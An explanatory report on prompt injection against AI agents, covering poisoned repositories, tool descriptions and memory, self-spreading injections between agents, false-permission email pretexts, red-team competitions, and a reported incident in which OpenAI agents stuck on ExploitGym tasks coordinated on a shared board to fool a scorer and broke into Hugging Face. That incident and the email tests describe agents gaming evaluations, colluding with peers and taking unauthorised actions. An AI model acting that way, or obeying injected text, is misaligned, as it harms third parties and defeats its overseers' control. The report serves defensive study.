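Friendly Fire is closer to deception than to redirection. The user wanted a security review, and running a security check is a sensible part of one. The agent kept to the task but trusted the code's developers to say how it should be inspected. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, though an experienced one would hesitate to run a tool supplied by those developers.

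AI Agent Store (2026), which compiles industry news, describes a case from Mitiga, a cloud security company, as a live incident. A candidate's take-home programming exercise contained a poisoned repository. A coding agent with permission to run commands automatically collected the user's Amazon cloud credentials and sent them out in under two minutes. It is unclear whether someone lost real credentials or Mitiga staged the attack on a live system.

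Tool descriptions reach the agent even earlier than repository files do, and the publisher can usually change them later. Adversa AI, a security vendor, lists a walk-through of an attack in which a poisoned tool targets a finance agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. That attack is also a demonstration, but the malicious skills on ClawHub were real attacks attempted by a similar route, at least where they worked by injection.

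### Stored memory

Memory differs from the other routes because strangers rarely write to it directly. The agent reads hostile content somewhere else and saves part of it as a note about the user, a past task or a trusted source. When the agent later retrieves the note, the stranger's words are mixed in with its own records. The original page or email may be gone by then, and the user has no reason to connect the agent's odd behaviour with something it read weeks earlier.

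DeepScience, an automated digest of research, describes a demonstration called MemVenom that targeted agents which browse the web and look up records of earlier tasks. The researchers placed one poisoned entry, either text or a specially made image, in an agent's memory. The entry had no effect until a particular trigger appeared in a later task, when the agent retrieved it and began working towards the attacker's goal. They tested three agent systems and four models, including some from the GPT-5 family. The demonstration assumes that an attacker can get the entry into memory, which is often the harder part of the attack.

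Microsoft found that real companies have tried to plant memories in AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons. These attempts were commercial and fairly mild, but someone who wanted Dana's assistant to trust a false supplier could ask it to remember the supplier in the same way.

### How few losses are public

Publicly confirmed thefts through hostile content are hard to find. Microsoft knows of no customer harmed through EchoLeak, ShadowLeak was not evidence of a campaign against real users, and the Mitiga case is unclear. Most of the other cases became public because the people who found the flaws announced them.

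This silence is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a successful attack may leave few traces. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, not from the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the transfer might therefore not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's security software. A redirected agent may also finish its assigned task normally, as in the example of Dana's payroll file. Companies that do discover a theft often have reasons not to disclose it.

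Still, many security firms are looking for victims, and any of them would gain attention by documenting one. If thefts of this kind had been common and costly by 2026, more cases with a named victim would probably have surfaced. The public record is consistent with the products being open to attack while criminals mostly used other methods, but it doesn't rule out careful attacks on a few chosen targets.

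### How one agent passes an instruction on

Suppose Dana's firm adds a second agent to do the bookkeeping. It can open the payroll folder, which her mail assistant cannot, and it never reads outside mail. The two agents exchange requests all day. If a hostile email redirects the mail assistant, the assistant can ask the bookkeeping agent for the payroll file. This looks like any other request from the mail assistant, so the bookkeeping agent sees no sign that an outsider is behind it. The attacker can then use the bookkeeping agent's permissions without ever contacting it directly.

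An agent may well trust a request from another agent more than it would trust a web page, though the reasons for expecting this are better developed than the measurements. In many systems one agent divides up the work and others carry it out, so they are expected to act on the messages they receive, whereas a web page seldom has a legitimate reason to contain instructions for them. Messages between agents also tend to lose information about where their content came from. An instruction hidden in tiny type looks suspicious in a page's code, but it no longer does once the first agent has restated it in a list of next steps.

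Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested how far an instruction can travel in this way. They built a chain of agents in which the first read an email, a PDF or a web page, and others, such as a strategist, summariser, editor and writer, worked on the result in turn. All the agents ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old OpenAI models. The hostile text told each agent to drop its normal role, carry out a task suited to its tools, and repeat the whole text to the next agent. For comparison, they used a simpler text that asked the first agent to pass on a single instruction and did not copy itself any further.

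The researchers paired 120 user requests with three types of attack (scams, false content and links to malware), which made 360 combinations. They also tested data theft with invented personal records. A theft counted as successful only if one agent read the hostile document, another fetched the records, and a third wrote code to send them out.

When every agent saw the full message history, the self-copying text outperformed the simpler one in all attacks except theft. Its success rate was about 14% higher with GPT-4o, and it was about three times as effective with GPT-3.5. For theft in longer chains, the simpler text did slightly better, probably because the self-copying text required agents to copy a long message accurately on top of their other tasks. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often, since one agent that failed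 to pass it on broke the chain. The simpler text rarely got beyond two agents in that setting.

The attacks worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari examined the failed attacks and found that, with the self-copying version, GPT-4o had ignored the hostile text in 66% of them, against 9% for GPT-3.5, which was more likely to do nothing or make an error. Some of GPT-3.5's apparent resistance was therefore incompetence, and a developer could not count on it after upgrading to a better model.

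In a second experiment, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs. One agent began with the hostile text in place of its normal instructions. The text reached all agents in a town of ten after 4.7 turns on average, and all agents in a town of twenty after 6.3. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of affected agents can at most double each turn, so reaching ten agents would take at least four turns and reaching twenty would take at least five. On that assumption, the text spread almost as fast as it could.

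But the speed depended on the agents' memory. Before each conversation, an agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and the hostile text was written to get a high importance score. When it wasn't written that way, the number of affected agents soon fell to zero, so an instruction that agents receive but do not keep recalling may stop spreading without intervention.

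### A kitchen with several robots

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) shows that hostile content can spread even when agents send each other no messages. In a simulated kitchen, robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. In the standard set-up, one call to the model contained what every robot could see and returned an action for each. The hostile text was a false notice saying that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that someone should break them. The researchers added it directly to what a robot "saw", so they did not test whether a camera could read such a notice.

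In the tests with two robots, Alice and Bob, only Alice received the notice at first. Bob took at least one harmful action in each of five runs, although nothing hostile appeared in his own observations. When only Bob received the notice, Alice never took a harmful action. With three robots, a notice given to Alice affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, while a notice given to Charlie affected neither of the others.

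Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this pattern to Alice coming first in the prompt, and suggest that the model has already chosen her action before it processes the text in Bob's observations. That is hard to reconcile with their design, in which the model receives all the observations in one call and so has the whole prompt before it writes any action. The pattern may owe more to the model's tendency to assign the breaking to the second robot and the food to the first, even when both had received the notice. When only Alice received it, she averaged 0.6 harmful actions per run and Bob averaged 2.0, so someone investigating the broken mug would probably suspect Bob, whose inputs were clean.

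The researchers then repeated the Alice-only test, in which the robots shared one call to the model, and compared it with a version that made a separate call for each robot. Bob's rate was three runs in five with the shared call and none in five with separate calls. The original test had given five in five under the same shared-call conditions, which shows how much results vary with so few runs. The study had 252 runs in total, but most conditions had only five.

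Even with separate calls, hostile text could still reach the robots through their shared memory. After eleven single trials with other wordings failed, the researchers wrote a notice claiming that the egg was contaminating the food Bob had to move. The notice entered the shared memory in all five runs, and in four of them Bob began to explain his ordinary work as protecting the food from contamination. In one run he broke the egg, after he had finished his own task and had nothing else to do. Until then, the assigned task had kept him from acting on the false claim, even while the claim shaped his reasoning.

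A single model planned for all the robots, so this was not quite spread between agents, and the study offers little evidence of how far one independent agent trusts another's messages. It does show that developers can unintentionally create a path between agents by putting the agents' observations or notes in a shared place. Neither experiment shows an infection spreading among agents in commercial use. Injections are common on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but post counts do not show whether any agent obeyed one or passed it on.

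### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as saying that "no human directed the attack". The incident is relevant here because agents can lead one another to do things their principal does not want, even when no outside attacker has written to them.

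The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve secret data. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared system for downloading software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

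The board spread a false belief as well as plans, though nobody had planted it to deceive the agents. The agents worked out early how to calculate the secret data without doing the task. Having read the paper about ExploitGym, they also believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had calculated. Established users of the board told newcomers about the scorer, and hundreds of agents joined projects to fool it.

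Agents turned to Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another repeated the method and posted it on the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

METR had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour to find out why they joined. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, so between 25 and 46 had at least one of the two peer-related reasons. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and it found that its analysis agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint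 of the agents they were studying.

The large number of agents that joined does not prove social influence. Most ran on the same model and faced similar problems, so they might have made the same choice independently once they had the same information. Experiments in which an agent risked its own result to learn something for the others are better evidence. Some coordinating agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little working time left. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the results could save hundreds of others. The volunteer apparently went ahead, reasoning partly about fairness. Even in these experiments, self-interest was weak but not absent, since many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing.

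METR says that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. One researcher told METR's investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. The incident therefore gives a reason to think training can make agents more responsive to peers, but it does not show how large the effect is.

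Agents could also hold each other back. One agent found working email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Both agents were nonetheless using a computer that the group had broken into.

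## Why can an agent not simply ignore instructions from strangers?

A stranger's text ends up in the same prompt as the principal's request, however it arrives. Dana could instruct her assistant to obey only her, but the model may misjudge which words are hers, and many of her tasks will require it to follow instructions written by strangers.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, including the role tags that the surrounding software inserts to label one passage as the user's and another as a tool's output. An attacker normally can't write a real tag, but the model has to learn in training how to treat the text under each one. No built-in barrier stops a sentence under the tool tag from affecting the next action just as the user's own words would.

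*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling the two apart. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, still lists this as a basic weakness of current models.

Models learn to treat roles differently, but partly through shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) finds that a model may infer a passage's role from the type of task it contains or from how close it is to the start of the text. These shortcuts usually work, since the developer's instructions come first, but they can fail. For example, if the developer tells the model to extract the verbs from a text, and the text is a request to repeat a phrase, the model may repeat the phrase instead of extracting the verbs.

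Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the same confusion inside models. They built role probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity at each token and estimate which role the model has assigned to it. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text placed under each of five role tags, so that only the tag differed. Then, in 200 real conversations for each of four open models, they moved the user's text under the tool tag. The probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text was the user's, and never more than 20% that it was a tool's. The tag had some effect on the role the models assigned, but how the text sounded had a much larger one.

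The confusion also predicted whether an agent would obey. The researchers hid a fixed command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. The highest-ranked wordings were simple claims that the text came from the user.

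This correlation could arise because some wordings are more persuasive for other reasons. Better evidence of cause comes from a separate experiment in which the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning. When researchers changed the text's style but kept its argument, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may be better at identifying where text came from.

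Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist a planted command either by detecting that it came from a web page or by recognising it as a known type of attack. They conclude that current models mostly do the second, which works until an attacker finds a new wording. This approach also makes models less useful to honest users, because a model that has learned to treat every upload as a possible attack is less likely to carry out one that a user requests.

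### Why databases were easier to protect

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, for which programmers found a reliable fix long ago. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison misleads people into expecting a similar fix.

Suppose a website inserts whatever a visitor enters as a customer name into a database command that looks up that customer's record. A visitor can type text that ends this command early and adds another, perhaps one that returns every record. The database runs both because it receives them as one string. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database determines what the command will do without using the visitor's text, which arrives separately and can only fill the slot.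 If someone enters a command as a name, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds no match. This works without anyone recognising the attack, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

A language model has no separate slot for data. According to David C, inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and every part of the prompt can influence that token. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but the technology doesn't enforce the distinction. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks developers can only reduce the risk and the damage with a language model.

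His claim that the problem may never be fully solved is a judgement about current designs. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, proposes changing a model's architecture so that instructions and data have different internal representations from the start.

### Instructions that the agent should follow

Even a perfect boundary of that kind would not solve the problem. Unlike a database, which never needs to execute a customer's name, an agent often needs to follow instructions in the documents it reads. If Dana asks her assistant to install drawing software using the setup guide in its repository, the assistant has to follow instructions written by strangers. The same is true if she asks it to order the ingredients for a recipe. And if she reads the summary of her mail and replies "please deal with Tom's request", the assistant has to find the minutes and send them to Tom. An agent that never followed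 instructions found in data could not do any of these tasks.

One warning sign in OpenClaw's guide to prompt injection is text that tells the agent to read a file or web address and do exactly what it says. The warning is sensible for a stranger's email, but Dana's request about the setup guide is essentially the same instruction, and it is an ordinary task because it comes from her.

A better rule would be to follow a stranger's instructions only when the principal has asked the agent to, and only as far as they serve the task. Applying that rule still takes judgement. The ninth step of the setup guide might send the computer's passwords to the software's developers. Dana asked the assistant to follow the guide, but she plainly wouldn't want it to do that. The Friendly Fire demonstration exploited this difficulty by recommending what looked like a security check to an agent whose user wanted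 a security review.

Text can also change what an agent should do without giving it an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. How the agent should treat the request depends on whether that is true. If the agent ignores all such claims, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

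### From commands to pretexts

Attackers have moved from crude commands to false pretexts, which are harder to filter. Some companies put a filter, sometimes called an AI firewall, between the agent and the outside world to separate hostile text from harmless text. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie and reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks.

An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian illustrates the difficulty. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. The hostile version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the harmless version merely made a request or mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored every email. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a filter rates a random hostile email as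 more suspicious than a random harmless one. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers had removed all the vocabulary that such filters look for, so a poor score was almost guaranteed. But better training alone would not fix a filter that sees only the email, because the assistant's authority to reply depends on what the user said, which is not in the email.

An assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, received the same emails. When the user had asked only for a summary, it replied to 54.0% of the emails containing a false claim of authority and to 49.8% of the others. The false claim made little difference, because the assistant overstepped about half the time without one. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. On a separate set of 4,300 injections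 of a more conventional kind, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign flagged only 54.6% as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results concern one defence on one model, so they can't support a general conclusion about safety training.

### Contextual integrity

If the presence of an instruction is not the problem, the agent needs another test to tell Tom's request from the thief's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take theirs from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information violates privacy depends on the norms of the setting, not on the information alone. A patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor would violate those norms by passing it to the patient's employer.

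A norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the type of information, the subject (the person it is about), and the transmission principle (the condition that permits the flow, such as consent or a legal duty). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. The sender becomes whoever originated the request, and the transmission principle becomes the authority the user gave the agent. When Dana's assistant forwards the payroll file, the subjects are her colleagues, the receiver is an outsider, and no transmission principle permits it. Tom's minutes, by contrast, go to a colleague with Dana's permission.

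Norms can also be wrong or out of date. Nissenbaum's theory therefore includes a second stage for evaluating whether an information flow serves the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. An agent that identifies all five parameters correctly can still get this evaluation wrong.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian derive three ways to make an agent break a norm. An attacker can misrepresent a flow by supplying a false value for one of its parameters. The attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgement of what is legitimate without changing the parameters, or mix several flows in one message so that permission for one carries over to another.

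To test misrepresentation, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The user had asked only for a summary, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent any email. Claude attempted each of 150 scenarios in three separate runs, and in each run it could revise the email up to 15 times, with feedback after every failure. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Most of the successful emails contained false evidence that the user had already given permission. In one case, the assistant at first flagged the claim as a prompt injection. When a revised email presented it as the user's own words, the assistant stated as fact in its reasoning that she had given permission.

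In the tests of manipulated judgement, the attacker was allowed to appeal to urgency, custom or the harm from delay, but not to invent permission. The attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worked in 79.0% of scenarios on GPT-5.2, though the attacker sometimes broke the rules and the researchers treat that figure as illustrative. In one run, a fellow speaker at a conference pressed for confirmation that the user would attend. The assistant offered to send it if the user agreed, but after further revisions sent it without asking. In another run, the attacker invented a standing arrangement after pressure had failed. The assistant became more guarded and told the user that it had no record of such an arrangement.

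Two further experiments had no attacker. In the first, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something else. For example, a finance director allowed the agent to fetch reports for a colleague, who then asked it to approve an expense. Each of the 300 scenarios ran with and without a history of properly handled requests. The second experiment tested mixed flows, in which a colleague's email asked for both an internal action that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. The 100 scenarios ran with and without a statement from the user that outside messages needed approval.

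| Model | Unauthorised requests carried out, no history | With history | Unapproved outside messages, no stated limit | With stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

The models still carried out more than 90% of authorised requests, so the history did not make them generally reluctant. One sentence from the user stopped the unapproved messages in two of three models, so much of this overstepping seems to come from vague delegation, which users can partly correct. The researchers note that a history can also be a weakness, because someone who shapes an agent's early interactions may change what it treats as allowed.

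### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, because for any forbidden flow, an attacker can construct a context in which it looks appropriate.

Imagine an email from a new accountant who writes that Dana agreed by phone to send the payroll file. In one case she did agree. In the other, a thief wrote the same email. If everything the assistant can observe is identical, it must behave in the same way in both cases. Let *p* be the probability that it sends the file. Its chance of error when the email is false is *p*, and its chance of error when the email is true is 1 − *p*, so

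*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two error rates is 50% or more, and an agent that always makes the same choice is always wrong in one of the two cases.

The proof is sound, though it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. An assistant that never sends the file (*p* = 0) never falls for this attack, but it also refuses the real accountant. The theorem shows that agents face a trade-off and doesn't establish which side of it they should choose.

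The choice depends on how often each case occurs and what each error costs. Let *q* be the share of such emails that are false, *L* the loss from obeying a false one, and *C* the cost of refusing a true one. Refusing is better on average when

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Suppose that one email in a thousand is false and that refusing a genuine request costs £10 in delay. If a stolen payroll file would cost the firm £50,000, obeying costs £50 per email on average, and the assistant should refuse. If stolen meeting minutes would cost £100, obeying costs 10p, and the assistant should send them. These figures are invented, and the share of false emails would not stay fixed, because attackers would send more requests of the kinds the assistant was known to grant. But the trade-off is mild for very harmful actions that are seldom urgent. It is worst for actions like paying invoices, which are routine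 and expensive to get wrong.

### What the agent can check

The theorem applies only when the two cases look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted check on whether the action is appropriate removes the ambiguity, and that they have not proved that every deployment contains such a pair of cases. In the payroll case, the assistant could make this check by asking Dana.

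Their test assistant had few such options. Its only tool sent email, so it could not search the user's sent mail for the permission that the attacker had invented. Its instructions also told it to send email without asking the user when sending was appropriate. The 96.7% figure therefore describes an agent that had to judge claims of permission almost entirely by how they read. A firm could instead accept permission only through Dana's own chat window. False evidence in an email would then have no effect, as long as ordinary software enforced the rule. If the model had to enforce it, the confusion between roles would return.

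The researchers reply that an attacker can invent an unlimited number of contexts, while each check covers only some of them. This is a good objection to checks on particular claims, such as whether a cited company policy exists, but a weaker one to checks on actions. A thief can invent endless reasons for sending the payroll file outside the firm, but the assistant has only a few ways to send it, and a confirmation at those points would apply whatever the reason. These confirmations require Dana's attention, and if she receives thirty a day she may approve them unread. A good pretext might fool her as well. An agent that has to ask is also no longer fully autonomous, and the researchers' claim that the trade-off always arises is about full autonomy.

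Checking identity and authority also helps more against redirection than against deception. A digital signature can show that an email came from the supplier's account, but not that the supplier is honest, that nobody has taken over the account, or that an important client will leave unless someone replies today.

People face the same difficulty, since the theorem doesn't depend on the agent being a machine. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan ask why a fast-food worker would not hand over the cash drawer to a customer who asked for it while ordering a burger. The worker knows what is normal in the job, has procedures to follow, and can ask the manager. These defences sometimes fail. One caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers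 to strip-search their employees.

Schneier and Raghavan think current models are far more gullible than people, partly because developers train them to answer confidently, so a model will "just make the call" where a worker would consult the boss. That is too sweeping, since several of the assistants in the email experiments stopped and asked. They also call prompt injection unsolvable in one passage, but the evidence better supports another passage, where they say nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through one channel could be immune.

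### Does a possible attack have to be a cheap one?

A proof that some deceptive message exists doesn't show how much work it takes to write one. Similarly, a burglar can open nearly any lock, but people still buy good ones because they make burglary slower. The formal version of the impossibility argument accounts for this by including limits on the attacker's tools, access and spending. If those limits are tight enough, there could be no feasible attack in a particular deployment.

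The email experiments suggest that a successful attack can take little work. The attacking model's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, and no scenario allowed more than 45 attempts. But the attacker had unusual help. It could read the assistant's standing instructions, and the researchers had told it which kind of false evidence to prefer. After each failure, it also received an analysis of what had gone wrong, whereas someone writing to Dana's assistant would normally get no reply.

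But an attacker can practise on a different system first. The researchers sent the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, to other models. The emails worked on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. This weakens David C's suggestion that defenders watch for failed tool calls because attackers have to refine their attacks. An attacker who has refined an email on a private copy may need only one attempt on the real target.

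However, the emails in these tests mostly sought routine confirmations, such as a reply that someone had received a document or would attend a meeting. An assistant may accept little evidence for those and still require much more before releasing a payroll file. The attacker also worked from prepared scenarios with plausible names, dates and reference numbers. A thief would have to find out who Dana's accountant is, how the firm handles payroll and what she might believably have agreed to, then repeat that research for the next firm.

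## How often do attacks on current agents succeed?

In the email experiments, one model attacked one simple assistant. Two public competitions give a broader picture, because hundreds of people attacked many models for prize money. Gray Swan, a company that develops tools and tests for attacking AI systems, ran both with support from AI developers and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. The entrants worked much harder than most people who write web injections, so the results apply more to determined attackers than to the average hostile page.

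### The 2025 competition

The first competition ran for a month from 8 March 2025, drew almost 2,000 participants and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios in which an agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and entrants tried to make it break a particular rule. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, and entrants did not know which model they were attacking. AI systems judged the entries, and human experts from the government institutes could review appeals.

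Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. These totals give a success rate of 3.4%, but the organisers report an average of 12.7%, probably mainly because they divide successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts.

The average also combines two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, which is close to a jailbreak, the entrant talked to the agent as its user, for example getting an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. In an indirect attack, the entrant planted instructions in data such as a log entry. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised purchase, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%. Entrants could choose their method, so the two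 groups of attacks may also differ in who made them and which scenarios they targeted. Still, these agents were plainly not good at applying more scrutiny to the data they read than to their users' messages.

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario. But every attack had already succeeded against at least one model, so someone inventing an attack from scratch would usually need many more than ten attempts.

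### A competition for attacks the user does not notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, with 464 participants, 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool. All the attacks were indirect, and nearly all had to make the agent take a specified harmful action while keeping any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

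In most scenarios, ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model then graded the reply. Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

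Success rates also varied by type of task. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools such as a mailbox or a shop, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer through screenshots and clicks, and 2.5% on coding agents. This order did not hold for every model. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when operating a computer than when calling tools, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it was operating a computer.

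These rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about half of those. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Dana would lose her payroll file whether or not her assistant mentioned sending it, so the rates of harmful action are more relevant to her. Concealment matters afterwards, because a user who notices the theft can change passwords or disconnect the agent.

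In other respects the rules favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action they needed to trigger, and could watch the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks that must work in a single turn. This is reasonable for ordinary attackers, who know less, but the bound is not strict because a more skilled group with more than three weeks could have done better.

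The success rates for indirect attacks in the two competitions, 27.1% in the first and 3.2% in the second, aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that agents became eight times safer. The first competition counted sessions rather than attempts, allowed attacks that took several turns, and did not require concealment. An agent that forwarded a private file and then admitted it would have failed in the first competition but could have passed in the second. The scenarios and most of the models were different too. The choice of denominator alone can change a rate several times over. The 8,648 successes in the second competition are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging.

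### Transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, failed against 53% of the attacks it received, while Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not competed, failed against 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks that worked on strong models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks in the collection that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits a weakness most models share, while weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks.

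This affects how much an attacker gains from practising in private. The emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked well on models from Google and OpenAI, as one would expect if attacks transfer from more robust models to less robust ones. An attacker who practises on a free copy of a weak open model would probably learn little that works on Opus. But Anthropic sells access to Opus, so an attacker can usually pay to practise on it directly.

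Some attacks also transferred between tasks with very little rewriting. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with such a template does not need a new idea for each victim. However, the scenarios gave participants details of the target that an outsider would have to discover.

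### Capability and training

Dziemian and colleagues found only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to fool. They compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against higher-scoring models (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the two were unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against one as against the other.

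Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more resistant to attack. Differences between families were larger and did not follow capability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than its capability. The organisers of the first competition had reached a similar view. In their data, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

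The evidence that capability does not strongly affect resistance to injections is better than the evidence that training explains the differences between models. Companies differ in many ways besides how they train against injections, and neither competition varied the training while holding the rest constant. But if resistance came automatically with capability, models with similar test scores should not differ this much. Developers who want models that resist manipulation apparently have to work on that separately from capability.

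### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the two competitions. Gray Swan has since held more rounds, and AI companies now use attacks collected from them as benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes one such benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, it has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and replaced the benchmark from the first competition because Claude models had almost stopped failing on the old one.

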